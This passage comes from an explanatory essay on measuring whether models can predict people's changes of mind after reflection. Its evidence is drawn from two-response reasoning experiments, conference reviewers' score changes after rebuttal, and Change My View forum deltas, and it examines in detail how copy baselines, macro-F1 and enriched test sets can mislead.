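A bigger worry is that participants may have deliberated very little in the second stage. They earned 30 to 50 cents for 16 problems and had no new information to consult. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA-JTF3*, a planned cross-cultural experiment, starts from the finding that deliberation corrects only a small fraction of intuitive errors, but adds that people correct more of them when given feedback and a reason to be accurate. It also notes that the evidence so far comes from Western, educated and rich populations. The 11% change rate therefore describes people who were paid little to reread a puzzle, and five days of research on a politician's claim could change far more answers.

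### A second look at a diagnosis

A doctor who rereads a patient's file before signing off on a diagnosis is in much the same position as these participants, but with more at stake. Whether rereading helps depends on the two rates underlying the table: how often people correct a wrong first answer and how often they abandon a right one.

Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right in 70 of 100 cases, and that when she rereads the cases she changes her answers at the same rates as the participants did on the conflict problems about probability. She corrects 15% of her 30 wrong diagnoses, which is four or five, and abandons 10% of her 70 right ones, which is seven. She changes 11 or 12 diagnoses in total and becomes slightly less accurate. At those rates, rereading improves her accuracy only if more than 40% of her first diagnoses are wrong.

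Real doctors presumably do better, because they know more about medicine than most people know about formal logic. The rates can also vary a lot between kinds of problem. On the no-conflict probability problems, people abandoned only 2% of their right answers and corrected 55% of their wrong ones. At those rates, the same doctor would correct 16 or 17 diagnoses and spoil one or two. A second look helps her most when the wrong diagnosis was a careless slip. It helps least when the evidence in the file suggests the wrong disease, and then she probably needs a new test more than another reading.

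A system trained to predict her final diagnoses could match 88% of them in the first scenario and 82% in the second by copying her first diagnoses. The two scores are close, even though deliberation was harmful in one scenario and very useful in the other.

### How much of the change is chance?

People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to having more time to think. They may misread a word, click the wrong button or choose differently on a question where they find both answers equally convincing. A re-ask control, in which a group answers twice under the same deadline, measures how often this happens, but the 2017 experiments didn't include one.

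The no-conflict problems offer a rough substitute. Intuition and logic agree on these problems, so reflection has less to correct. Yet people changed 9.1% of their answers to the logic problems without conflict, against 9.6% with conflict. The changes also ran almost equally in both directions, as they would by chance. For the probability problems, the gap was wider, at 6.4% without conflict against 13.3% with it. Some of the changes on no-conflict problems were surely real corrections, which would make the substitute overstate how often people change answers by chance. It could also understate this, since people who feel torn between two answers probably waver more by chance.

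In two of the experiments, people changed 11.0% of their answers to conflict problems when they could forget the dots before their second look, and 10.6% when they still had to remember them. This is another hint that most changes did not come from effortful thought, because having to remember the dots should then have prevented more of them. However, these were different people, the second group had also faced a deadline for the first answer, and Bago and De Neys considered the changes too few to test whether memory load prevents corrections.

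Surveys of moral preferences usually ask each person a question only once, as Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. This is risky if the answers are meant to guide an AI system. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes a study that asked more than 400 people, in three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again in a later session, people changed their answer around 6 to 20% of the time on average.

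This range includes the 11% from the two-response experiments and most of the 5 to 13% from Evans's pilot, even though nobody had asked these people to think harder between sessions. This doesn't show that deliberation has no effect, because choosing between patients is a different task from working out a probability, and some of the instability was probably more than noise. The researchers fitted a model of each person's decisions, and several of these models shifted significantly over time. People may think about a hard moral question between sessions without being asked to.

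The timing of a re-ask control affects its estimate of how often people change their answer by chance. If the researcher repeats the question immediately, people remember their answer and repeat it, so the estimate is too low. After a week they may have reflected on the question, which would make the estimate too high. The fairest design gives both groups the same questions and the same interval, and keeps one group busy with another task while the other deliberates.

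### The ceiling on change recall

Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of answers change after deliberation and 8% change when a researcher just asks the same questions again. Out of 1,000 answers, 120 would change after deliberation, but about 80 would have changed anyway. Deliberation would be needed to explain only the other 40, a third of the changes.

A predictor that had learned everything there is to know about reflection could foresee those 40. If it made no false reversals, it would match 880 + 40 = 920 verdicts, against 880 for the copier. Its change recall would be 33%, and so would its skill over copying. In general, if c is the change rate after deliberation and n is the change rate on re-asking, the ceiling is

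1 − n / c.

If we use the no-conflict problems in place of a re-ask control, the ceiling on change recall is about 52% for the probability problems and 5% for the logic problems. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that a change recall of 30% could be poor for the probability problems and higher than is possible for the logic problems.

The subtraction is correct only if chance changes are as common among people who deliberate as among people who are just asked again, and they may not be. Careful thought could prevent slips in the second answer. If it cut chance changes from 8% to 4%, reflection would account for 80 of the 120 changes instead of 40. But long thought could instead make people waver more over evenly balanced questions, and then reflection would account for fewer than 40.

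The ceiling also assumes that chance changes can't be predicted. A predictor could reach 100% recall by predicting a change every time, but it would be wrong in 880 cases out of 1,000. It could pass the ceiling with fewer errors if it knew people's usual answers. Suppose each person has a usual answer to each question and gives it 96% of the time. Two answers from the same person will then differ in 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7% of cases, close to the 8% in the example. In half of those cases, the person gives the unusual answer first and then returns to the usual one. A predictor that knew the usual answer, perhaps from the person's replies to similar questions, could predict these returns. It would catch about 40 more changes, raising its recall to two-thirds.

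Those extra 40 would improve the predictor's score even if it had learned nothing about reflection. An evaluator can check for this by running the same predictor on the people who were only asked again. If it predicts their changes just as well, it has learned to detect slips.

Estimating the ceiling takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent answers in each group, the four-point difference between 12% and 8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.6 points. The share of changes that need reflection could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to just over half.

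### Reversals of confident answers

People have some idea which of their first answers they will change. In the 2017 experiments, confidence in a first answer was about 15 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the person went on to change it. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* also reports that people felt less sure a first answer was right when they later changed it. But in the experiment that used only the dots, the gap for probability problems was five points and not statistically significant.

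Bago and De Neys explain changes of answer with two competing intuitions. The stronger one becomes the first answer, and the larger the difference in strength, the more likely the person is to keep it. In their example, someone whose intuitions have strengths 4 and 1 answers confidently and keeps the answer, while someone with strengths 3 and 2 doubts the answer, thinks about it longer and may change it. If they are right, chance should also affect the answer most often when the strengths are close, so an unsure person's change of mind is comparatively weak evidence that reflection had any effect.

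Changes to answers that people felt unsure about are also the least useful to predict, because a developer can easily find those answers by asking for confidence ratings. When a person is confident and wrong, the rating gives no warning, and the output of a model that has learned to copy that person's first impressions gives no warning either.

Suppose the 200 shaky answers in the earlier example are the ones people felt unsure about. A predictor that used only people's stated confidence could then find the 80 changes among them, but it would miss all 20 cases where someone was sure of an answer and later rejected it.

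To test whether a predictor has learned about reflection, an evaluator should therefore report change recall separately for confident first answers. This requires far more data than an overall score. At a rate of 20 reversals of confident first answers per 1,000 questions, a test that includes 100 such reversals needs 5,000 questions that people have answered both quickly and after deliberation.

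## Predicting how reviewers' scores change after rebuttal

Unlike the people in the two-response experiments, reviewers at a scientific conference get new material to read before they settle on a final answer. In computer science, where leading conferences rank alongside journals, three or four researchers usually read each submitted paper and score it independently. The authors answer the criticisms in a *rebuttal*. The reviewers then read the rebuttal and each other's reviews, may discuss the paper, and can revise their scores. Conferences therefore have thousands of cases in which the same person judged the same paper twice, and these judgments had consequences for the authors.

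A reviewer's first score can stand for the fast judgment and the final score for the deliberated verdict. The first score may not be fast, since a reviewer can spend hours on it, but here too most scores don't change. Three research groups have built models to predict the changes. The models predict many of them correctly, mainly because reviewers tend to move towards their colleagues' scores.

### How many scores change

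*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) uses reviews from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) that reviewers had agreed to share. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) use reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes them. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) has the most recent figures, which cover EMNLP 2025, another conference on language processing.

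| Conference | Possible scores | Reviews | Kept | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 1 to 6, whole points | 3,870 | 87% | 6% | 6% |
| ICLR 2022 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 12,863 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| ICLR 2024 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 26,878 | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 46,353 | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| EMNLP 2025 | half-point steps | 3,006 | 70% | – | – |

The different scales make these rates hard to compare. At EMNLP, 24.2% of scores moved by exactly half a point and only 5.5% by more. An ICLR reviewer who had given a 6 and now liked the paper slightly better had to raise the score to 8 or leave it at 6. Some changes of mind also don't show up in the scores. At NIPS 2016, a machine learning conference, about 10% of reviews changed after rebuttal, but *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) notes that reviewers may have rewritten their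 comments without changing the score.

The accuracy of the copy baseline also depends on whether the target is individual scores or a paper's average. At ICLR 2025, copying the pre-rebuttal scores would have matched 75% of individual final scores, but the average stayed the same for only 46% of papers. *Paper Copilot* (2025), a study of the same conference, similarly reports that the overall rating changed for 54.8% of papers.

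ICLR 2025 accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose after rebuttal and 8% of those whose average stayed the same. Kargaran and colleagues also ranked the papers by average score before and after rebuttal. Nearly 20% of the papers that started in the top 30%, which is roughly the share ICLR accepts, were no longer in it after rebuttal. A predictor that copied first scores would miss all of these changes. However, ICLR authors can revise their papers, so some reviewers may have been scoring an improved version rather than changing their minds about the same one.

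### What macro-F1 exposes

A model that predicted "keep" for every ACL review would be 87% accurate. To expose this kind of success, all three groups score their models by *macro-F1*. For each class (raised, lowered or kept), an evaluator calculates precision P and recall R in the same way as change precision and change recall, and combines them into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so the 248 lowered scores at ACL count for as much as the 3,377 kept ones. Always predicting "keep" gives the following result.

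| Class | Reviews | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3,377 | 87% | 100% | 0.93 |
| Raised | 245 | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Lowered | 248 | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | | | | 0.31 |

A model that always predicts the same class can't score above one third with three classes or one half with two, however common that class is.

### Three attempts at prediction

Gao and colleagues used about 790 reviews of papers for which they had an author response and at least three reviews. They gave a simple statistical model (logistic regression) the reviewer's own score, the average and spread of the other reviewers' scores, and the gaps between them. They also gave it measurements of the rebuttal, including its length, how polite, specific and convincing it was, and how closely its wording matched the review. They removed reviews with unchanged scores from the training data until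 half of those left had changed scores, then tested the model on reviews where changes occurred at their natural frequency.

Huang and colleagues predicted only whether a score would rise, and left out reviews that the paper's authors hadn't answered. They used a small neural network whose inputs were the reviewers' scores, numerical summaries of the review and rebuttal texts, facts about the paper such as its length, and measures of the authors' strategy, such as how often they replied and whether they cited references.

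Kargaran and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the strategies in the rebuttals, then combined the labels with the scores in a logistic regression. They drew 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, spread evenly across rebuttal outcomes, so score changes were probably more common in their test than at the conference. They report macro-F1 scores of 0.52 for three classes and 0.71 for two in the text, but 0.51 and 0.69 in the results table.

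| Macro-F1 | ACL 2018, three classes | ICLR 2022, two classes | ICLR 2024–25, three classes | ICLR 2024–25, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest class | 0.30 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0.34 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Reviewers' scores only | 0.53 | 0.62 | – | – |
| All features | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The samples and classes differ between columns, so figures can be compared only within a column. All the full models clearly beat a copier on this measure. The last model predicts lowered scores poorly, with an F1 of 0.18. Kargaran and colleagues present it as a way to find influential features, not as a benchmark.

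Macro-F1 can also make a model look better than it is. The precision and recall that Gao and colleagues publish for each class imply that their full model correctly predicted about 78 of the 140 changes (a recall of 56%), but also wrongly predicted a change for about 158 of the 652 reviewers who kept their score. Its accuracy was therefore about 72%, against 82% for always predicting "keep", which amounts to copying the first score. Its skill over copying was about −57%.

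The model probably raises most of its false alarms because it was trained on balanced data, in which half of all scores change. Balancing the data was sensible because the experiment was meant to find out what goes with a change. But a macro-F1 well above the copier's doesn't mean a model's predictions are closer to people's verdicts.

### Moving towards the group

In both experiments that tested the features separately, the reviewers' scores alone did nearly as well as all the features together. At ACL, adding the rebuttal measurements raised macro-F1 from 0.526 to 0.540. Gao and colleagues call this gain statistically significant, but their per-class F1 scores average 0.541 and 0.543, which would make the gain only 0.002. With the rebuttal measurements, the model caught about eight more changes and produced about 21 more false alarms.

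The model also gave more weight to the reviewers' scores than to the rebuttal. At ACL, the strongest predictor of a rise was the gap between the other reviewers' average and the reviewer's own score, with a weight of 1.04. No measure of the rebuttal had a weight as large as 0.2. At ICLR, the strongest predictors were the reviewer's own first score and the average of the others. A high first score made a rise less likely, with a weight of −1.01. A rebuttal that backed its clarifications with evidence was associated with a rise, but its weight was only 0.23.

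The scores moved as these weights suggest. ACL reviewers who raised their score had started at 2.65 on average, and those who lowered it had started at 4.17, compared with an overall average of 3.17. About as many scores went down as up, which is hard to explain by author replies meant to raise them. At ICLR, the average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9 to 10%. It shrank by more than 40% for papers chosen for oral presentation. Some of that is selection, because ICLR is more likely to choose a paper once all its reviewers like it.

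Predicting that a score will move towards the other reviewers' scores is therefore a second shortcut. Suppose one reviewer gives a paper 3 because it lacks a comparison with an older method, and the other three give it 6. The authors might reply that the comparison is already in the appendix, or they might thank the reviewer and promise to look into it. A model that uses only the scores makes the same prediction in both cases. It may well predict correctly that the score will rise, and an evaluator would count that towards its change recall, even though the model can't distinguish a reply that addresses the criticism from one that doesn't.

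Evaluators therefore need a second baseline besides the copier, one that moves each score towards the other reviewers' scores, to measure how much the argument improves a model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' scores-only model comes close to such a baseline, and their full model beat it by 0.014 at most. A more direct test would be to give the model real rebuttals of different quality for reviews with the same pattern of scores, and check whether it correctly predicts which reviewers changed their minds.

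The distinction matters for systems that learn to write rebuttals. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes one trained partly on 12,000 real author responses. Its developers treated a response as high-quality if the reviewer later raised the score, and then scored those responses by hand. The hand scoring gives some protection against crediting a weak reply for a rise that the other reviewers' scores caused.

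### Does the argument really matter so little?

The weak results for rebuttal text may be partly due to weak methods of analyzing it. Gao and colleagues judged how convincing a reply was with a model trained on arguments from web debate forums, and measured its relevance by comparing average word meanings. Neither method can check a reply's claims about the paper against the paper itself. Huang and colleagues compressed each text into a list of numbers, and Kargaran and colleagues reduced the rebuttals to labels. None of the three groups gave a current language model the whole exchange and asked it to predict what the reviewer would do. Such a model might extract much more information from the text.

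Even the cruder measurements were more helpful for predicting score changes when the decision was close. Among borderline ACL papers, the specificity, relevance and convincingness of replies all had weights above 0.2 for predicting a score increase. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, cites a separate analysis that found rebuttals changed scores, but only within limits set by the initial reviews.

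Some features can also make a model look better at prediction than it is. In Huang and colleagues' data, measures of the submitting authors' strategy alone separated raised scores from the rest fairly well, and one of those measures was the number of replies. In the ICLR 2024–25 model, the third most important feature was the number of notes the reviewer wrote. But reviewers who raise a score often write to say so, and authors often reply to thank them, so a model that counts those messages is partly detecting a change that has already happened.

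*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on how reviewers respond to new evidence when they have no other reviewers to follow. In the experiment, 108 researchers reviewed an invented paper. Half first saw a chart that had supposedly frozen, which made the paper's method seem to improve on the baseline by only 0.02 points. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical error and showed them the working chart, in which the improvement was 0.4 points. The other half saw the working chart from the start.

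Of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction, 15 raised their overall score on a scale of 1 to 10, nine by one point and six by two. The average across all 54 rose from 5.5 to 5.9, compared with 6.0 in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gave no good evidence that reviewers cling to their first score, though with so few people it couldn't rule out a moderate tendency to do so. The result is still a reason not to treat every unchanged score as stubbornness. The new evidence was clear and favourable, and 39 of the 54, reasonably or not, kept their overall score.

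Colleagues' scores can influence reviewers even without any argument. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from reviewers who didn't exist. The tasks were too different to learn much from comparing 47% with 15 out of 54, but both influences are evidently real.

Conference data don't separate the effect of rebuttals from the effect of seeing other reviewers' scores, and the evidence is mixed. Many of the score changes at ICLR 2024 and 2025, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for most rebuttals. But when authors at ICLR 2022 didn't reply to a review, its score rose only 2.8% of the time, against 18% overall. If seeing other reviewers' scores were enough to change a reviewer's mind, more of those scores should have risen. However, authors who don't reply have often given up on the paper,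 presumably with good reason, so those scores may have been unlikely to rise anyway.

Some of the movement may also be chance, as when a reviewer who was harsh on a bad day returns to a more usual score. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews, so they can't attribute the convergence to influence alone. To reduce conformity, Gao and colleagues suggest hiding each review from the other reviewers and letting each reviewer respond only to the authors. A conference that did this for a random half of its papers would also provide the missing comparison.

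### When following colleagues is reasonable

Gao and colleagues interpret the convergence as a conformity bias, but it may also be good judgment. Suppose four equally reliable reviewers make independent errors, and one gives a paper 3 while the others give it 6. Without other information, the best estimate for all four is the average, 5.25. The harsh reviewer should go up by 2.25 points without even reading the rebuttal, and the others should come down by 0.75. The outlier would therefore move most even if the reviewers were updating sensibly and felt no pressure to conform.

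Reviewers can also have better reasons than averaging to change their scores. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes discussion as a chance for reviewers to correct each other's misconceptions. A reviewer who learns from a colleague's review that a proof is sound after all has been persuaded by an argument, even if the authors didn't make it. In a model based only on the scores, this would appear as movement towards the group.

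In their own trial at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020, Liu and colleagues tested a cruder kind of influence, whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first. The organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion of some papers and the most negative reviewer to open it for others. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the first set of papers should have had a higher acceptance rate, but Liu and colleagues report no evidence of this. That counts against one form of herding. However, reviewers had already seen each other's scores, so they could still have been drifting towards the average.

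In a study of medical care reviews that Stelmakh and colleagues cite, discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but it didn't make different pairs agree more. If discussion had been leading people to the right answer, separate pairs should have moved closer together too. Averaging also loses information, even when each reviewer does it sensibly. In the example, the person who makes the final decision would see four scores of 5.25 instead of a 3 and three 6s. The average is the same, but that person can no longer see the disagreement, which may have meant that one reviewer noticed an error the other three missed.

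Whether conformity is a shortcut depends on what the prediction is for. If a conference wants to forecast its own final scores, the other reviewers' scores are legitimate evidence, since they probably help to cause the result. But if the model has to predict what one person would conclude after thinking alone, like Hugh in Christiano's essay, there is no group for that person to move towards. A model that had learned about changes of mind from peer review would lack its most useful feature, the other reviewers' scores, and might do little more than repeat Hugh's first reaction.

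### First reviews paired with final scores

Researchers often have only one of the two scores. The public records of ICLR and NeurIPS may overwrite a first score with the final one, so Huang et al. and Kargaran et al. had to save the first scores soon after the reviews were posted. A reviewer may also change the score without updating the text, so someone who downloads the data later can easily pair a review written before the rebuttal with a score given after it.

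Lu measured this effect using the EMNLP 2025 reviews, for which both the reviewer's first score and the score after rebuttal are available. Four open language models predicted each review's score from its text. The table shows the share of predictions within half a point of each of the two scores.

| Model | First score | Score after rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 76% |
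| Qwen3.5-9B | 73% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79% | 75% |
| Always the commonest score | 71% | 70% |

The mismatch made three of the four models look better, although one would expect it to hurt because the text explains the first score. This could happen if those models guess too high and scores mostly rose after rebuttal, as they did at ICLR, but that is only a guess. Readers could easily mistake the improvement for an ability to predict reviewers' final scores, but the models hadn't seen the authors' reply or the other reviews.

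The mismatch also changes how the models compare with a baseline that always predicts the most common score. By root mean squared error, only Qwen3.5-27B beat this baseline at predicting the first score, while every model except gpt-oss-20b beat it at predicting the score after rebuttal. The top-ranked model changes too. A developer who had only the final scores would choose Qwen3.5-9B, although Qwen3.5-27B better predicts the score the reviewer had in mind when writing.

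## Tests with extra changes of mind: the Change My View forum

A test set enriched with changes of mind gives an evaluator more of them to count, but it also alters most of the scores, sometimes so much that a predictor scores well on the test but would do worse than a copier in use. Several of these test sets come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion.

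### A forum that records changed views

*Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) describes how the forum works. A user posts an opinion they accept may be flawed, with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and other users argue against it. If an argument changes the poster's view, the poster replies with the Greek letter delta and explains how and why. Typing "!delta" also works, according to *ArgCMV* (2025). The forum opened in January 2013 and had more than three million users by March 2023.

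The delta is an unusually direct label because the person whose mind changed awards it to a particular argument. But it fits the pattern of fast judgment and deliberated verdict only loosely. Posters have already written out their reasons, so the original opinion is hardly a snap judgment. They may award a delta for a partial change, and a missing delta can mean that they kept their opinion, stopped reading or changed their mind without admitting it. A predictor that copied the original opinion would always predict no delta.

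In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected about 20,600 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years. Among those with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, about 70% ended without a delta, so a copier would be right about 70% of the time. Deltas are much rarer per message. Discussions averaged about 60 messages, and those with any deltas averaged 1.5 deltas. Even if 30% of all discussions had a delta, fewer than one message in a hundred earned one.

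### Choosing between two arguments

For the main test, Tan and colleagues paired each line of argument that had earned a delta with the unsuccessful one in the same discussion whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with it. They trained models on 3,456 of these pairs to pick the argument that had earned the delta, then tested them on 807 later pairs.

In one pair, the poster believed that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame for accidents. Another described driving at 65 mph, catching up with a car doing 40, and barely having time to react. The poster awarded the delta to the second challenger.

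Both arguments in a pair address the same person and the same opinion, so a model gains nothing by learning which topics or posters make persuasion easier. Copying is also impossible, because exactly one argument in each pair succeeded and "no change" isn't an available answer. A random guess is right half the time.

Longer opening replies tended to win, so word count alone picked the winner about 60% of the time. Features that compared the reply's vocabulary with the original post's reached 65.1%, and successful replies used more content words that the poster hadn't. To rule out length as the explanation, Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The vocabulary comparison still worked nearly as well, although word count no longer helped.

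A model with 65% accuracy on this test has learned something about persuasive writing, but the test can't show whether the model can predict when someone will change their mind. This is because the test always presents two arguments, exactly one of which worked, and a model wouldn't have that guarantee in practice.

### Predicting who is open to change

Tan and colleagues' second task is closer to predicting verdicts. The model uses only the original post to predict whether its writer will award a delta to anyone. The researchers kept the natural proportions, with roughly 70% of posts ending in no change, and used 10,743 posts for training and 1,529 for testing. Posters sometimes edit a post to say they have changed their mind, so the researchers removed explicit edits and dropped every post containing the word "changed".

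They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post that ended in a delta than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best model reached 0.54. In a pilot study, people who saw two posts and had to say which writer would change their mind were right 50% of the time.

The models found a few signs of openness. Posters who wrote "I" were more likely to change their minds than those who wrote "we", and words such as "anyone", "certain" and "nothing" were associated with resistance. But with an AUC of 0.54, the model probably identifies very few posts where a delta is more likely than not, so always predicting "no delta" would be nearly as accurate as the best use of the model. The forum had looked more predictable with the matched pairs, mainly because that task was easier.

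### A high F1 with no skill

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, tested language models on discussions from Tan and colleagues' data. They cut off the discussions of 3,051 original posts at random points and asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to rate from 1 to 10 how likely each poster was to change their opinion. They converted the ratings to probabilities, then rescaled these using a small amount of data.

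The table gives their scores for two model sizes. F1 is for the outcome "delta" alone. The last row is a calculation explained below.

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | −0.222 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rescaled | 0.236 | −0.022 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | −0.350 | 0.555 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, rescaled | 0.238 | −0.030 | 0.776 |
| 64% for every discussion | 0.231 | 0 | 0.78 |

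The model did worse than a reference forecast, with a skill of −0.030, despite a seemingly good F1 of 0.776. The share of discussions that ended in a delta explains this. Freeborn and colleagues don't give that share, but it can be estimated from their scores. Their method follows *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024), where the usual reference is a forecaster who states the average outcome every time. Dividing each Brier score by one minus its skill gives the reference's score, for example 0.238 / 1.030 = 0.231, and the result is the same for all four rows. If a share p of the discussions ended in a delta, stating p every time has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which equals 0.231 when p is about 64% or about 36%.

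We can practically rule out a delta rate of 36%. At that rate, the model would need a real ability to tell the discussions apart to reach an F1 of 0.776. For example, if precision and recall were equal, 78% of the discussions it picked would have ended in a delta, against 13% of the rest. Predicting 78% for every discussion in the first group and 13% for every discussion in the second would give a Brier score of about 0.13, and it is hard to see how rescaling could have failed to produce such an improvement.

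At 64%, someone who always answers "yes" has a precision of 64% and a recall of 100%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 1 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.78,

about the same as the larger model after rescaling. The jump from 0.555 to 0.776 could therefore come from the model answering "yes" far more often, without any better idea of who will be persuaded. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that both rescaled forecasts remain worse than the reference by the skill score.

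The 64% rate is also more than twice what Tan and colleagues found in busy discussions, so the sample had extra changes of mind, intentionally or not. At a 10% rate, the same "always yes" predictor would have an F1 of only 0.18. An F1 score for changes of mind therefore means little unless the reader knows how common they were in the test.

Freeborn and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in each reply. Concessions and empathy were associated with more deltas, and direct challenges to the poster's argument with fewer. The researchers report that these labels improve the forecasts, but they publish the tactics' weights rather than a Brier score for the combined model, so a reader can't tell whether it beats the constant 64% forecast. Challengers may also concede points more readily when the discussion is already going well, so a concession may be partly a sign of success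 rather than a cause.

Language models can sometimes forecast conversations, despite the Llama models' poor results. Sicilia and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eight other outcomes, such as whether a dispute between Wikipedia editors would turn into a personal attack. Its forecasts had a skill of up to 9%, a small gain over stating the average.

### What enrichment does to a score

Suppose a predictor catches 70% of changes and raises a false alarm on 20% of the answers people keep. The table compares its scores on 1,000 cases when half the answers change and when 10% do.

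| | 50% changed | 10% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes caught | 350 of 500 | 70 of 100 |
| False alarms | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 79% |
| Copy baseline | 50% | 90% |
| Change precision | 78% | 28% |
| Skill over copying | 50% | −110% |

The same predictor has similar accuracy in both columns, but it makes half as many errors as a copier on the half-and-half set and more than twice as many at the natural rate. False alarms cause the reversal, because at the natural rate there are nine kept answers for every changed one. This predictor beats copying only where more than about 22% of answers change. It might therefore be useful for Tan and colleagues' busy discussions, where 30% of posters changed their view, and harmful for answers to a survey.

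Change recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both columns because each is calculated from only one kind of case. AUC does not change either, for the same reason. An evaluator with an enriched test set can report these three measures without adjustment and recalculate accuracy, precision and skill for the rate of changes expected in use.

That recalculation assumes that the kept answers in the test are typical of kept answers in general. *Winning Arguments* chose unsuccessful arguments that resembled successful ones, so its kept answers are not typical, and the false-alarm rate is probably too high. It also took them only from discussions where the poster changed their mind about something, so the set has no arguments addressed to people whom no argument persuaded, and adjusting for the change rate can't make up for those missing cases.

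### Newer models on the same forum

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight more recent language models, including GPT-5.5. The study paired each of 3,016 opening replies that had directly earned a delta with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply from the same discussion. Unlike Tan and colleagues' models, the language models judged each reply separately. In one version, the model played the poster and judged whether the reply had changed its view. In the other, it acted as an outside observer and predicted the poster's reaction.

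When the models played the poster, they were wrong in 41 to 46% of cases. GPT-5.5 did best, with 59% accuracy where guessing would get 50%. If it had to choose between the two replies in each pair, with a coin flip whenever it had given both the same answer, it would also be right 59% of the time. Tan and colleagues' 2016 regression got 65% on its own pairs. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than the regression but didn't obviously do better, though the comparison is rough because the regression had trained on this forum, could compare the two replies and was tested on different pairs.

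Chen and colleagues report both kinds of error for several models, which is enough to calculate how the models would perform on other data. The last two columns assume that 10% of replies change the poster's mind, which is a high estimate for single replies.

| Model and role | Change recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, half changed | Accuracy, 10% changed | Precision, 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
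| GLM-4.7, poster | 38% | 27% | 56% | 70% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, poster | 57% | 44% | 57% | 56% | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, poster | 84% | 75% | 54% | 31% | 11% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, observer | 24% | 17% | 53% | 77% | 13% |
| Always "no change" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% | undefined |

On the balanced test, the models perform similarly, and all of them slightly beat the copier. When 10% of replies change a mind, the models' accuracy ranges from 31% to 77%, below the copier's. Their predictions of a change are right 11 to 14% of the time, compared with 10% for picking replies at random.

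In the two Gemini rows, the model accepted most arguments when prompted as the poster and rejected most when prompted as an observer. Its accuracy on the balanced test hardly changed, so the new role mainly affected how often it said "yes". All eight models shifted in the same direction. At a natural change rate, switching from the poster prompt to the observer prompt would raise Gemini's accuracy from 31% to 77%. This gain would come only from moving closer to copying, but a developer might easily mistake it for a better understanding of people.

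People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, as Tan and colleagues had also found, but the language models favoured replies with similar vocabulary. The models' predictions also agreed with one another much more than with the posters' judgments, so taking a vote among several models would remove little of the error.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a language model to compare arguments in pairs and explain how they differ, then a statistical model to turn the explanations into scores for each argument. On the Change My View data, this method produced readable features and an accuracy comparable to established baselines. A decade of better language models has brought little improvement, perhaps partly because a delta depends on things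 that aren't in the reply, such as how closely the poster was reading.

### Correcting a forecast for the natural change rate

A model trained on data in which half the cases are changes of mind gives probabilities of change that are too high for ordinary use, where changes are rarer. If we know how the data were enriched, we can correct these probabilities.

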